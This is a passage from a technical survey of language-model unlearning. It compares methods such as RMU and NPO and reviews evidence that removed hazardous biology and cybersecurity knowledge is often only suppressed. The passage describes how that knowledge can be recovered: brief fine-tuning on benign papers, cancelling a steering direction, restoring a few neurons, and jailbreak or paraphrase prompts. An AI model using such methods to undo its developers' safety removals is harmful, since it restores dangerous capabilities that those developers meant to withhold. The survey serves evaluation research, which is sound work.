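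averaged over the tokens of each text. The first term pulls the hidden state for every token of hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, c times u. The second keeps the hidden states for harmless text where the original model had them. A large c makes the states for hazardous text unusually long vectors, which the later layers struggle to process. Li and colleagues changed only the chosen layer and the two before it, and alternated between biology and cybersecurity texts.

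Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, explained how steering a model's internal states affects its answers. If all hazardous tokens lead to nearly the same state, the later layers can barely distinguish them. The logits become partly random, and the model loses confidence in every continuation and gives wrong or nonsensical replies.

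RMU also needs careful tuning of the layer and of c. Dang and colleagues found it less effective in the middle and later layers, where the hidden states can already be longer than c, and fixed this by adjusting c to the hidden states' length. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, got better results from a middle layer than from an early or late one, and found that a badly chosen c could even work against forgetting. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats the layer as a setting to tune.

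### The retain penalty is an anti-forgetting method

Developers commonly use one of three retain penalties. They can train on the retain data, keep the model's output probabilities close to the original model's, or keep its hidden states close:

$$\mathcal{L}_{data} = \mathbb{E}_{R} \left[ -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{output} = \mathbb{E}_{R} \left[ \mathrm{KL}\left( p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{ref}(\cdot \mid x) \right) \right]$$

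$$\mathcal{L}_{state} = \mathbb{E}_{R} \left\| h_\theta(x) - h_{ref}(x) \right\|^2$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

All three methods are familiar from continual learning. Training on retain data is replay. Output matching is close to DER, but compares probabilities instead of logits. State matching is the version of LwF that Alssum and colleagues used to preserve refusals, but it runs on the retain set instead of a customer's data. Teams removing knowledge and teams protecting refusals could therefore share much of their code.

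The reference model in these formulas is the model before unlearning, which still has all the hazardous knowledge. The penalty keeps the new model close to it only on retain examples, so in principle the two parts of the loss are compatible. They conflict when the retain examples draw on the knowledge that the developer wants to remove. Li and colleagues had collected retain sets on harmless biology and computing, but found that RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set, "so as not to relearn the unlearned knowledge", so they used WikiText instead. They give no figures for the difference, but the choice probably contributed to the model's losses in virology and computer security, since the retain set did not specifically protect those subjects. The company with the coding assistant would likewise have to leave some security-related code unprotected or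 accept weaker removal.

### Which penalty works best?

Wang and colleagues compared the penalties by taking the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the ordinary loss on a given dataset, much as A-GEM does to detect a conflict. A negative value means that the next unlearning step will make the model worse on that dataset, so the ideal is a strongly negative value on the forget set and zero or more on everything else.

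No forget term achieved this by itself. With gradient ascent, the values for other data fell about as far as those for the forget set. Wang and colleagues then added each penalty in turn to NPO, using Llama-2-7B and aiming to forget 5% of the fictional authors in TOFU. State matching behaved erratically. Output matching and training on retain data both protected the model, but output matching protected it more, so Wang and colleagues recommend it as the default.

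Wang and colleagues gave every penalty the same weight α, although squared distances between hidden states and differences between probabilities are in different units. A penalty with a weaker effect may only have needed a larger α. They also tested the penalties only with NPO, whereas state matching was designed for RMU.

Gradient ascent also failed in their final tests, even with output matching. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B after forgetting 5% of the authors, all with output matching. The first two columns show extraction strength, which is high when the model needs little help to reproduce the original answers. The unlearning did not use the questions about other authors.

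| Forget term | Forgotten authors | Other authors | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Training on replacement answers | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Weighted gradient ascent, the researchers' own fix, multiplies each token's contribution to the update by a power of the token's current probability, so tokens the model already finds unlikely have little effect. It did best here, but the model still lost much of what it knew about authors it was supposed to remember. The penalty protected the examples it covered better than similar examples it didn't cover.

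Other evidence favours plain training on retain data. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B forget 40 real-world facts and scored the overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones. In both models, gradient ascent with output matching reduced the score to zero on the forgotten facts and on all the others. Gradient difference, which trains on retain data instead, kept scores of 0.62 and 0.52 on the other facts, down from more than 0.8 before unlearning.

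Before the first step, the model and its reference are identical, so output matching has a gradient of zero and starts to restrain the model only after it has changed. That may be enough with NPO but too little with gradient ascent, which doesn't slow down as NPO does. Output matching therefore seems a reasonable default with NPO, but not the best choice for every unlearning method.

### How much protection is enough?

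A stronger retain penalty can improve forgetting as well as preserve general ability. Zhang, Lin and colleagues varied the weight of retain training alongside NPO. General ability rose steadily with the weight, while forgetting improved as the weight went from 0 to 2 and worsened between 2 and 5. They measured forgetting by resemblance to a retrained model, which still writes fluent sentences, and they suspect that the penalty preserved the fluency while NPO removed the facts. Larger removals needed more protection, so they used a weight of 5 to forget half of the authors and 12 to forget nine tenths.

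Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, had already found a similar pattern in image generators, using EWC and replay to make them forget. They began with Bayes' rule, which relates the weights that suit the retain data alone to the weights that suit all the data:

$$\log p(\theta \mid R) = -\log p(F \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid F, R) + C$$

where C does not depend on the weights. The first term on the right asks for weights that make the forget data unlikely, as gradient ascent does. EWC supplies an approximation to the second, with its springs that tie each weight to its old value. A method for preventing forgetting thus turns up inside the formula for causing it.

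Heng and Soh made two changes to the formula in practice. The model's other images got worse without examples of what it should remember, so they added replay, using pictures the model had generated beforehand. Lowering the likelihood of the forget data also worked badly, because only a bound on that likelihood can be computed for these models. They instead trained the model to produce something else when asked for what it should forget, such as random noise for an airplane.

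The next table shows results on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. A separate classifier estimated the probability that images generated as airplanes were actually airplanes, and the ideal is 10%. Image error is a standard measure of quality for the other nine classes, and lower is better.

| Strength of EWC | Replay | Still an airplane | Image error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | n/a | 97.9% | 9.7 |
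| 1 | yes | 70.0% | 19.3 |
| 10 | yes | 15.6% | 9.1 |
| 50 | yes | 14.2% | 8.4 |
| 100 | yes | 23.5% | 8.3 |
| 10 | no | 73.7% | 126 |

With weak EWC or no replay, the model forgot airplanes less thoroughly and also drew the other classes worse. At the highest EWC strength, it partly regained the ability to draw airplanes. This may be because Heng and Soh computed the Fisher information from images of all ten classes, so the EWC penalty also protected the weights that matter for airplanes.

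The method also worked on Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, where requests for Brad Pitt produced an ordinary middle-aged man. It was less thorough at removing nudity, which many prompts evoke indirectly through an artist or a style. Knowledge of cyberattacks is probably also hard to remove thoroughly, since it has no single name that a developer could target. Changing the model's images of one celebrity also slightly altered its images of others who looked similar, which is an example of entanglement.

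### Editing the answer instead

Knowledge editing, a field related to unlearning, changes single facts in a model, for example when a country elects a new president. Li, Wang and colleagues used it for unlearning by making the new answer a refusal. Of the five editing methods they tried, AlphaEdit and WISE did well. AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions in the weights that should leave other stored knowledge alone, an idea similar to A-GEM's projection. WISE stores its edits in a separate side memory.

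They tested removal of the 40 real facts, which the models had learned in their original training, and of 20 facts about invented contracts, which they had added by fine-tuning. Each cell gives the overlap with the correct answers, first for the forgotten facts and then for the others:

| Method | Real facts, Llama-2 | Real facts, Mistral | Contracts, Llama-2 | Contracts, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
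| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.12 |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.36 |

On the real facts, AlphaEdit was competitive with gradient difference on both models, and it needed no retain set. WISE did well on Llama-2 but damaged Mistral badly. On the contracts, gradient difference was clearly better than both AlphaEdit and WISE. The results on real facts are more relevant because hazardous knowledge usually comes from a model's original training. However, removing 40 separate facts is very different from removing knowledge of a whole field such as cybersecurity.

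Two older editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, left the models unusable when used to make many edits. They worked much better once Li, Wang and colleagues merged several questions into one and gave them a single shared refusal. Unlearning allows this because "I don't know" can answer any number of questions, whereas each ordinary edit needs its own new fact.

In these tests, a model that refuses to answer gets a perfect forgetting score, even if its weights still contain the knowledge. This is worrying because Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on replacement answers increased the extraction strength of the old answers in all six of their experiments. The models had become better at completing the text they were supposed to forget.

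## Does unlearned knowledge return when the model is trained again?

After unlearning, a model may score low on hazardous questions because the knowledge is gone or because it is only suppressed. A relearning test, which trains the model a little more, can help tell which, because suppressed knowledge should return quickly, whereas the model would have to learn removed knowledge from the beginning.

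### What to compare the model with

"Quickly" needs a yardstick. The best one is a model that never saw the forget set and then gets exactly the same further training. Call the accuracies on the removed facts after this training A_u for the unlearned model, A_n for the never-taught model and A_o for the original model from before the unlearning. The share of the knowledge that survived is then roughly

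$$s = \frac{A_u - A_n}{A_o - A_n}$$

Suppose the unlearned model climbs from 25% to 60%, while the never-taught model reaches 58% and the original 78%. Then s is only 0.1 despite the large climb, because nearly all of it was ordinary learning.

Few experiments include a model that was never taught the subject, because making one means repeating the original training without that subject. Many experimenters have instead counted the training steps or examples the unlearned model needs to regain its old accuracy. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that this count has no baseline, because nobody knows how many steps a model would need if the knowledge had truly been removed. Some methods also make fine-tuning slower without removing any knowledge.

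Their own test avoids the problem by choosing training data that cannot teach the answers. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization began in 1948. Had it begun in 1949, the original training would have produced slightly different weights, and complete unlearning should erase that difference. In symbols,

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where Y is the answer to the question, U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this directly for a language model. Deeb and Roger estimate it by splitting the removed facts at random into two groups, T and V. They retrain the unlearned model on T and test it on V.

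A model retrained on T may answer questions from T correctly because it has just learned the answers. But T doesn't contain the answers in V, so a model that gets those right must already have had them in its weights. The unlearning acted on both groups at once, and training that undoes whatever blocked the facts in T tends to unblock those in V too. The facts must be independent enough that someone who knew all of T could not guess V. This independence lets the experimenter retrain for much longer without teaching the model the answers in V.

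### Facts that nobody gave back

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. They also used a set of invented birthdays, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. To remove the facts, they tried RMU, gradient difference and training on incorrect answers, and for the main results they kept only versions that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set. Then they retrained each model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest.

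On all three sets from the original training, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This figure slightly overstates recovery because it does not correct for guessing. If the original model scored 60%, a model that guessed every answer would reach 42% of the original's accuracy. A model that reached 88% would score about 53%, which is four fifths of the way from guessing to the original's score.

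A bigger weakness is that they ran the never-taught control only on the birthdays. A Llama that had never learned any of them scored at best 31.2% after the retraining, so learning some birthdays hardly helps a model guess the others. Learning some real facts might help it guess others. In WMDP biology, for example, the longest answer is right unusually often, and a model could learn to choose it from the questions in T. The results on historical years are the best evidence against this explanation, since the length of a year doesn't hint at the right answer and accuracy recovered there too.

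The results were different for the birthdays themselves. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but the recovery rate stayed below 35% for gradient difference and training on incorrect answers. Since the original model cannot score more than 100%, these models must have scored below 35%, hardly better than the model that was never taught the birthdays. These two fairly crude methods may therefore have removed facts added by fine-tuning, although they failed on facts from the original training. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, but they tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts. If they are right, TOFU is too easy a test, because models also learn about its invented authors through fine-tuning.

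They also checked whether their test detects knowledge known to be present. They taught birthdays to the first half of the model's layers, up to 98% accuracy, and then ran the unlearning on the second half only, so the first half still held every birthday. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on T brought it back to 83%. The test might still miss knowledge if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, so a low recovery rate is weaker evidence that knowledge is gone than a high rate is that it remains.

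If the retain penalty, which preserves a model's other knowledge, also kept the targeted knowledge in place, weakening it should allow real removal. When Deeb and Roger used RMU to remove historical years, they weakened the penalty until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but the years still came back after retraining. Leaving the penalty out often made no difference. These methods seem to fail because the forget term disrupts the model's answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

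### A handful of neighbouring examples

Earlier in 2024, Shengyuan Hu and colleagues showed that a small amount of fine-tuning, even on benign data, could bring unlearned knowledge back. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning was more robust than the refusals it was meant to improve on. They took the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had treated with RMU and made two more versions themselves. One used NPO, and the other used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training refusals, on questions about the same hazardous subjects.

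Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned each version on a handful of texts from the WMDP retain set for biology, which consists of general biology papers that Li and colleagues had screened to exclude hazardous papers and topics. To score a model, they took whichever of the four options it gave the highest probability as its answer, so that a refusal would not hide what the model knew. Before unlearning, Zephyr scores 64.4% on this test.

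| Protection | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO refusals | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

RMU did worse than refusal training. MMLU scores fell by less than two points, so the fine-tuning had not changed the models much in general. Fine-tuning on a larger sample of the same papers completely restored the hazardous knowledge in all three models. This test also lacked a comparison model that had never been taught the hazardous knowledge. But a handful of general papers can hardly contain the answers to 1,273 questions on other topics, so the models are unlikely to have learned them from scratch.

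Łucki and colleagues call this data unrelated, which is true of the particular facts, but the papers come from the same field as the questions.

### Newer methods and the same result

The evidence from 2024 covers a few methods, and later ones might have done better. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (September 2026), Ataee and Triantafillou compared a dozen methods on WMDP, then gave eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same small amount of training on text from the forget set. The table shows five of these versions before and after that training. Adaptive-RMU is the version of RMU that adjusts the size of its target to the length of the hidden states. General ability is accuracy on the MMLU subjects not close to the knowledge being removed.

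| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.8% | 44.2% | 65.7% |
| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 25.9% → 44.1% | 64.7% → 64.6% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9% → 68.7% | 25.6% → 44.2% | 61.4% → 64.6% |
| NPO | 52.9% → 69.4% | 27.6% → 42.9% | 62.9% → 64.7% |
| Align-then-unlearn | 69.8% → 70.5% | 44.1% → 44.0% | 65.7% → 66.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 26.6% → 26.6% | 26.8% → 28.7% |

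Averaged over biology and cybersecurity, retraining raised the RMU model's score by 27 points and the Adaptive-RMU model's by 30, returning both almost exactly to the original model's level. It also restored accuracy on harmless, related subjects. On a small set of virology and college biology questions, RMU had cut accuracy from 77.5% to 60%, and retraining brought it back to 77.5%.

The number of points a model regains after retraining is a poor way to rank unlearning methods. The model trained with DPO regained only 6 points, but it had lost little, and the align-then-unlearn model had lost nothing. Gradient ascent appears perfectly resistant to relearning because it damaged the model so badly that it could no longer answer questions on any subject. A relearning test therefore needs to be paired with a test of general ability, so that methods don't score well by ruining the model.

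There is little evidence about larger models. The clear results all come from models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which are small by the standards of late 2026. Ataee and Triantafillou also tested Qwen3-32B, but most of the methods failed to make it forget anything with the settings used, so in those cases it had no lost knowledge to regain.

Retraining also weakens methods designed for stability. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, August 2026) introduces a method that raises the model's uncertainty about each forgotten token to a set level and then stops. Before each forgetting step, it also repairs any damage to performance on the retain set. On TOFU, with a small Llama model, two standard jailbreaks that use only prompts extracted the forgotten answers less than 3% of the time. But retraining on the forget set reduced BLADE's overall score by 69% on average, and that of its closest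 rival, PDU, by 61%.

Both percentages describe the overall score, not the share of knowledge regained. That score combines general ability with two measures of forgetting, and it drops steeply when any of the three goes wrong. The retraining data also contained the facts that the test asked about, so a model that had never been trained on the invented authors would learn something from it, and its score would fall too. TOFU includes such a model, and retraining it the same way would show how much of the 69% is a return of old knowledge. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran the retraining test with a single random seed and accept that the method is vulnerable to retraining. They suggest that it pushes the model only just far enough to forget, with no safety margin.

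### Why unrelated data gives mixed results

Only someone who has the forget set can retrain a model on it. But if training on harmless data also restores the removed knowledge, a developer could undo the removal by accident, perhaps using only the retain data. The experiments appear to give conflicting results on whether harmless data has this effect.

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tested variants of RMU, some of which push the hidden states for hazardous text towards a direction that represents a concept, such as truthfulness, instead of a random one. Retraining the models on a small number of samples from the forget set restored the knowledge, as did retraining on samples from what they call "forget-relevant" data, but retraining on WikiText did not.

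Much of the contradiction comes from different labels for similar data. The "forget-relevant" data is the WMDP retain set, the same source that Łucki and colleagues call unrelated. Both groups found that training on harmless biology papers restores hazardous biology knowledge.

Training on WikiText probably fails to restore the unlearned knowledge for a reason specific to these models. WikiText was the retain set during unlearning, so the penalty had already kept the model close to the original on such text, and training on it again corrects little. Measurements by Ataee and Triantafillou fit this explanation. After RMU, their Llama model predicted WikiText as well as before, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, had risen about a hundredfold on harmless texts about biology and cybersecurity. Training on those texts corrects a large error, and the correction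 apparently extends to related hazardous text. Neither experiment was designed to test this explanation, so it remains an inference.

It also cannot be the whole explanation. In August 2026, a small independent test took six publicly released versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned on WMDP biology, and retrained them on GSM8K school maths problems. Maths is at least as far from biology as an encyclopaedia is, but the RMU version's biology score rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%, while its MMLU score fell by three points. The NPO version rose from 26.8% to 49.3%, but its score is hard to interpret because it wrote incoherent text in response to every question. Three others gained between 5 and 24 points.

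The maths test used a different base model and different unlearned versions from the WikiText test, and possibly a different amount of training. Its data was also in question-and-answer form, like the benchmark. Any of these differences could have affected the result. For the company with the coding assistant, the result on neighbouring data is more worrying, because ordinary programming tasks are about as close to cyberattacks as general biology is to dangerous biology.

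The sixth version in the August test, made with gradient difference, had collapsed. It scored 24.9% on MMLU, no better than guessing. After the maths training it scored 54.7% on MMLU and 54.1% on WMDP biology. This is fairly described as a general repair rather than the return of hazardous knowledge in particular, though school maths contains no biology, so the biology must still have been in the collapsed model. Even a collapsed model may therefore hold what its developer wanted to remove. In tests by Ataee and Triantafillou, a Zephyr model unlearned with gradient ascent also regained 16.5 points from a state close to guessing.

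### Is the model only a quick learner?

Even if these numbers are accurate, fast relearning may not show that the knowledge survived unlearning. An unlearned model retains its language ability and most of its general biology knowledge, which may let it learn a fact from very little text, whether or not it had learned it before.

This objection is strong against BLADE's 69%, because the training supplied the facts. It has much less force where the training could not have taught the answers, as with Deeb and Roger's held-out facts and the maths problems. Dang and colleagues provide a third case. They retrained one of their models, which used a random direction as RMU does, on a few hazardous texts about cybersecurity. Its biology score rose from 26.8% to 58.1%, compared with 63.9% for the original model, although texts about cybersecurity could not have taught it virology.

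The align-then-unlearn results offer a different kind of evidence that retraining restores old knowledge. The original Llama answered 44.2% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, so more than half were still left to learn. Align-then-unlearn had removed nothing, and the model it produced gained nothing from the same retraining, so the text was evidently not teaching new answers. Yet the models treated with RMU and Adaptive-RMU rose from 26% to 44% on that text, roughly the original model's score, and stopped there. A sceptic could reply that the questions the original model got right are the easiest to learn. Retraining a model that had never been taught the subject would settle this, but its developer would have had to keep the hazardous material out of its original training.

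A model can also fail to relearn knowledge that it still contains. When Dang and colleagues retrained models on a few hazardous biology texts, the random-direction model recovered to 59.0%, but a model steered towards truthfulness stayed at 25.3% and one steered towards positive sentiment reached only 29.1%. The latter two models both scored above 62% when the researchers cancelled the steering inside them, without any retraining. The small relearning test had therefore made steering towards a meaningful direction look safer than it was.

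Finally, regained scores on multiple-choice questions show that the weights still carry enough information to pick out the right option, but they probably overstate how much of the knowledge a person could get the model to explain. The August test examined the explanations that two of the models gave for answers that had changed. In the main check, which followed an edit to the models' internal states instead of retraining, 40% to 47% of these answers came with reasoning that supported the correct choice. The other explanations contradicted themselves or did not support the option chosen. A smaller check after the maths training found a similar pattern. The models' generally poor condition accounts for part of this, because even among answers that had been right throughout, only 60% to 63% came with supporting reasoning.

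## Is the knowledge deleted or only hidden, and when does that matter?

A relearning test probes a model's weights by training them again. Researchers can also look for the knowledge without any training, by examining the model's internal states or by asking for the answer in a different way. Let S be a piece of hazardous knowledge, H the hidden states that the model computes while it reads a question, and Y its answer. The model computes Y from H, so

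$$I(S; Y) \le I(S; H)$$

where I is mutual information, as before. The answer cannot carry more information about S than the hidden states do, but it can carry far less. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) derives separate bounds for the two sides and concludes that different parts of the model control them. The final stage, which turns hidden states into words, can bring the left side close to zero. The right side depends only on the layers before it.

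A single artificial neuron can illustrate how training hides knowledge without deleting it. A common type outputs max(0, s + b), where s is a score computed from the input and b, called the bias, is the same for every input. Suppose s is 3 when a certain fact applies and 0 when it doesn't. With b = 0, the neuron passes the 3 on. If training lowers b to −4, the output is 0 in both cases, although the network still computes the score. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) found this in a small network, where restoring one saved bias partly exposed the suppressed output. The paper warns that unlearning in language models may not follow the same dynamics.

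### Ranking the answers instead of the letters

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked for hidden knowledge in publicly released models trained with various methods to forget WMDP's cybersecurity material. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The figures below come from a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

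In the usual test, a model chooses A, B, C or D, and some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

A weakness of this ranking is that an answer's wording can make it more probable even to a model that knows nothing about the subject, so a model that had never learned any cybersecurity might rank the correct answer first more than a quarter of the time. On the other hand, 14 is probably an undercount. With two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, the correct answer ranked first only 32% to 47% of the time, so they seemed to have removed a good deal of knowledge. But cybersecurity questions shifted these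 models' hidden states in one consistent direction, and when the researchers cancelled that shift, the correct answer ranked first 72% to 84% of the time.

In several of the models, which each have about 460,000 neurons, restoring a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Those neurons probably did not contain the answers. In related experiments that 凤凰网 also describes, deleting a single fact involved changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested.

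Those experiments also include an example of entanglement. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to questions about a password cracker called John the Ripper and to questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to say "John". Disabling the neuron to remove knowledge of the hacking tool would also make the model less likely to name John as the Gospel's author.

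### Jamming the computation or blocking the answer

Shone and Dunlap treat a neuron as something that adds one fixed vector v to the model's hidden state, multiplied by the neuron's current activity a:

$$h \leftarrow h + a\,v$$

Unlearning can change when a neuron becomes active, how active it gets, or what it adds to the model's computation. In some of the models, any cybersecurity text activates neurons that disrupt the rest of the computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The methods that do best on the ordinary multiple-choice test appear to work this way.

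RMU is explicitly designed to have this effect, since its loss pushes the hidden states for hazardous text towards a random vector. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024), an informal note from a few days' work, had already examined the result in Zephyr-7B. On hazardous prompts, the unlearned model's hidden states suddenly became much longer at the eighth layer, and the model wrote gibberish. The researchers found the direction of the "junk" that RMU had added by averaging the difference between the hidden states of the original and unlearned models. They then removed that direction from every hidden state, using the same projection that A-GEM applies to conflicting gradients.

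The model became coherent again, and its WMDP scores recovered about 71% of what they had lost in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. But when asked about a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a drug, it answered in fluent English that no such mutation was known, though the original model had named one.

The note calls the unrecovered part "deep" unlearning. It suggests that RMU had redirected the output of neurons that used to help with hazardous questions, so their old contribution was still missing after the junk was removed. Preliminary checks of this were inconclusive. But the missing part was probably recoverable, because the fine-tuning test by Łucki and colleagues restored most of the biology score in the same model.

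Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simplified NPO) and TAR (a method meant to resist tampering) work differently, according to 凤凰网. The model seems to reach the right answer about halfway through its layers and then loses it shortly before the output. These methods amplified neurons that are active on every kind of text, making them 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times with TAR. Such neurons affect everything the model writes, which may be one reason gradient ascent damages other abilities so much.

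Other researchers have also found that unlearning acts mainly in a model's later layers. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's hidden states for the same text before and after unlearning. They were almost identical through the first two thirds of the layers, then diverged sharply. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), training that changed layer 30 left the knowledge readable inside the model. When the training changed layers 9 and 16 instead, the probability of correct answers at intermediate layers fell to 1.5% in English and 1.2% in Hindi. The paper describes this as removal. It could be, but jamming would also make the answers unreadable at those layers, so the claim would be stronger if the model also passed a relearning test.

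Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, had measured the balance between removing and hiding a year before Shone and Dunlap. They used an attribution score, which estimates how much neuron i contributes to an answer y:

$$A_i = h_i \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

A neuron with a positive score makes the answer more likely, and one with a negative score makes it less likely. If unlearning removed a fact, the positive scores should shrink. In a 3-billion-weight Llama model that had unlearned facts about celebrities, the positive scores mostly remained, while the negative scores grew in size by more than the positive scores fell. Some neurons had begun to suppress the answers, and Yang and colleagues call these spurious unlearning neurons.

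They tested this explanation by adding a penalty to gradient difference that stops negative scores from growing. If inhibitors make ordinary unlearning fragile, a model without them should recover less after retraining. They retrained each model on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest. The Llama model got 48% of the remaining facts right without the penalty and 15% with it. On a Qwen model, the penalty reduced the figure from 28% to 5%. These results support the explanation, though Llama also scored only 18% with plain NPO, which has no such penalty.

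### Asking the same thing in other words

Looking inside a model requires its weights, but customers using a model on the developer's computers can only send it prompts. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompts alone can reveal knowledge a model was made to forget. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) presents the study to a wider audience. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 invented authors in TOFU, then used four methods to make it forget two of them. A second language model wrote prompts to draw out the forgotten answers and rewrote those that failed. It used eight kinds of prompt, including role play, claims of authority, hypothetical questions and sentences to complete. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and scores above 0.2 counted as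 leaks.

| Method | Forgetting score | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | n/a | 87.5% |

AltPO is a variant of NPO that also trains the model on plausible alternative answers. A forgetting score of 1 means that a statistical test finds no difference between the unlearned model and one that never saw the two authors. SimNPO scored almost 1, but its model still leaked on three quarters of the attempts. The test used just 40 questions and can miss fairly large differences with so few, so the high scores were weak evidence of forgetting even apart from the leaks.

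The leak rates also have problems. One person checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible but wrong reply as a leak. Some answers are also easy to guess. In the example that Gupta and colleagues print, the correct answer is Kuwait City, the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

As with relearning tests, a fair comparison needs a model that never learned about these authors. If that model's leak rate were 60%, for example, NPO would have closed about half of the gap between it and the original, so the drop from 87.5% to 72.8% would be a much better result than it looks. Simply translating the questions into seven languages produced leaks in only 3% of replies, but by a different measure based on shared words. Replies in German leaked most often, while those in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese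 never leaked. That pattern might be due more to the measure than to the model.

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, ran a similar test on hazardous knowledge and found a method that held up. They tried several jailbreaks on models unlearned with WMDP biology and recorded the accuracy under whichever attack worked best. They also wrote 100 harmless questions about closely related biology, with the help of GPT-5.2. These are some of their results:

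| Model | Asked directly | Best attack | Related harmless biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 69.1% | n/a | 100% | 60.1% |
| with RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 26% | 40.2% |
| with SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 29% | 37.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | 65.9% | n/a | 98% | 58.7% |
| with RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 47% | 57.6% |
| with NPO | 25.3% | 51.7% | 26% | 42.3% |

RMU and SimNPO scored almost the same on Llama under direct questioning, but jailbreaks recovered most of the knowledge from SimNPO's model and hardly any from RMU's. RMU had heavily damaged the Llama model, which could no longer answer harmless questions from the same field. The Zephyr result is more useful because MMLU barely moved and the best attack added less than five points, although the model lost more than half of its related harmless biology knowledge.

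Diamant and colleagues suggest that resistance to attack shows whether knowledge has been erased from the weights or only suppressed. The relearning tests on Zephyr contradict this, because a little fine-tuning restored knowledge that jailbreaks could not. RMU seems hard to bypass with prompts but easy to undo with fine-tuning. How much that matters depends on whether an attacker can fine-tune the model or only prompt it.

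### Ordinary forgetting is often shallow too

This effect also occurs outside unlearning. In the 1980s, researchers noticed that when a neural network forgot old material while learning something new, it could recover all of the old material by rehearsing only part of it. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, used this effect by giving every connection two weights, one that changes slowly and one that changes fast. The slow weights hold the network's long-term knowledge. When later learning interferes with that knowledge, rehearsing some of the old associations adjusts the fast weights to cancel the interference, which also improves the other old associations.

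*Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) studied the effect in general and traced it to each association being spread over all the weights. Suppose a network with two weights had learned associations A and B perfectly, and later training then moved its weights by (3, 4). The error on A is 0.6 times the first shift plus 0.8 times the second, which is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. B depends only on the first weight, so relearning B undoes the first shift and leaves (0, 4). This reduces the error on A to 3.2 without any retraining on A.

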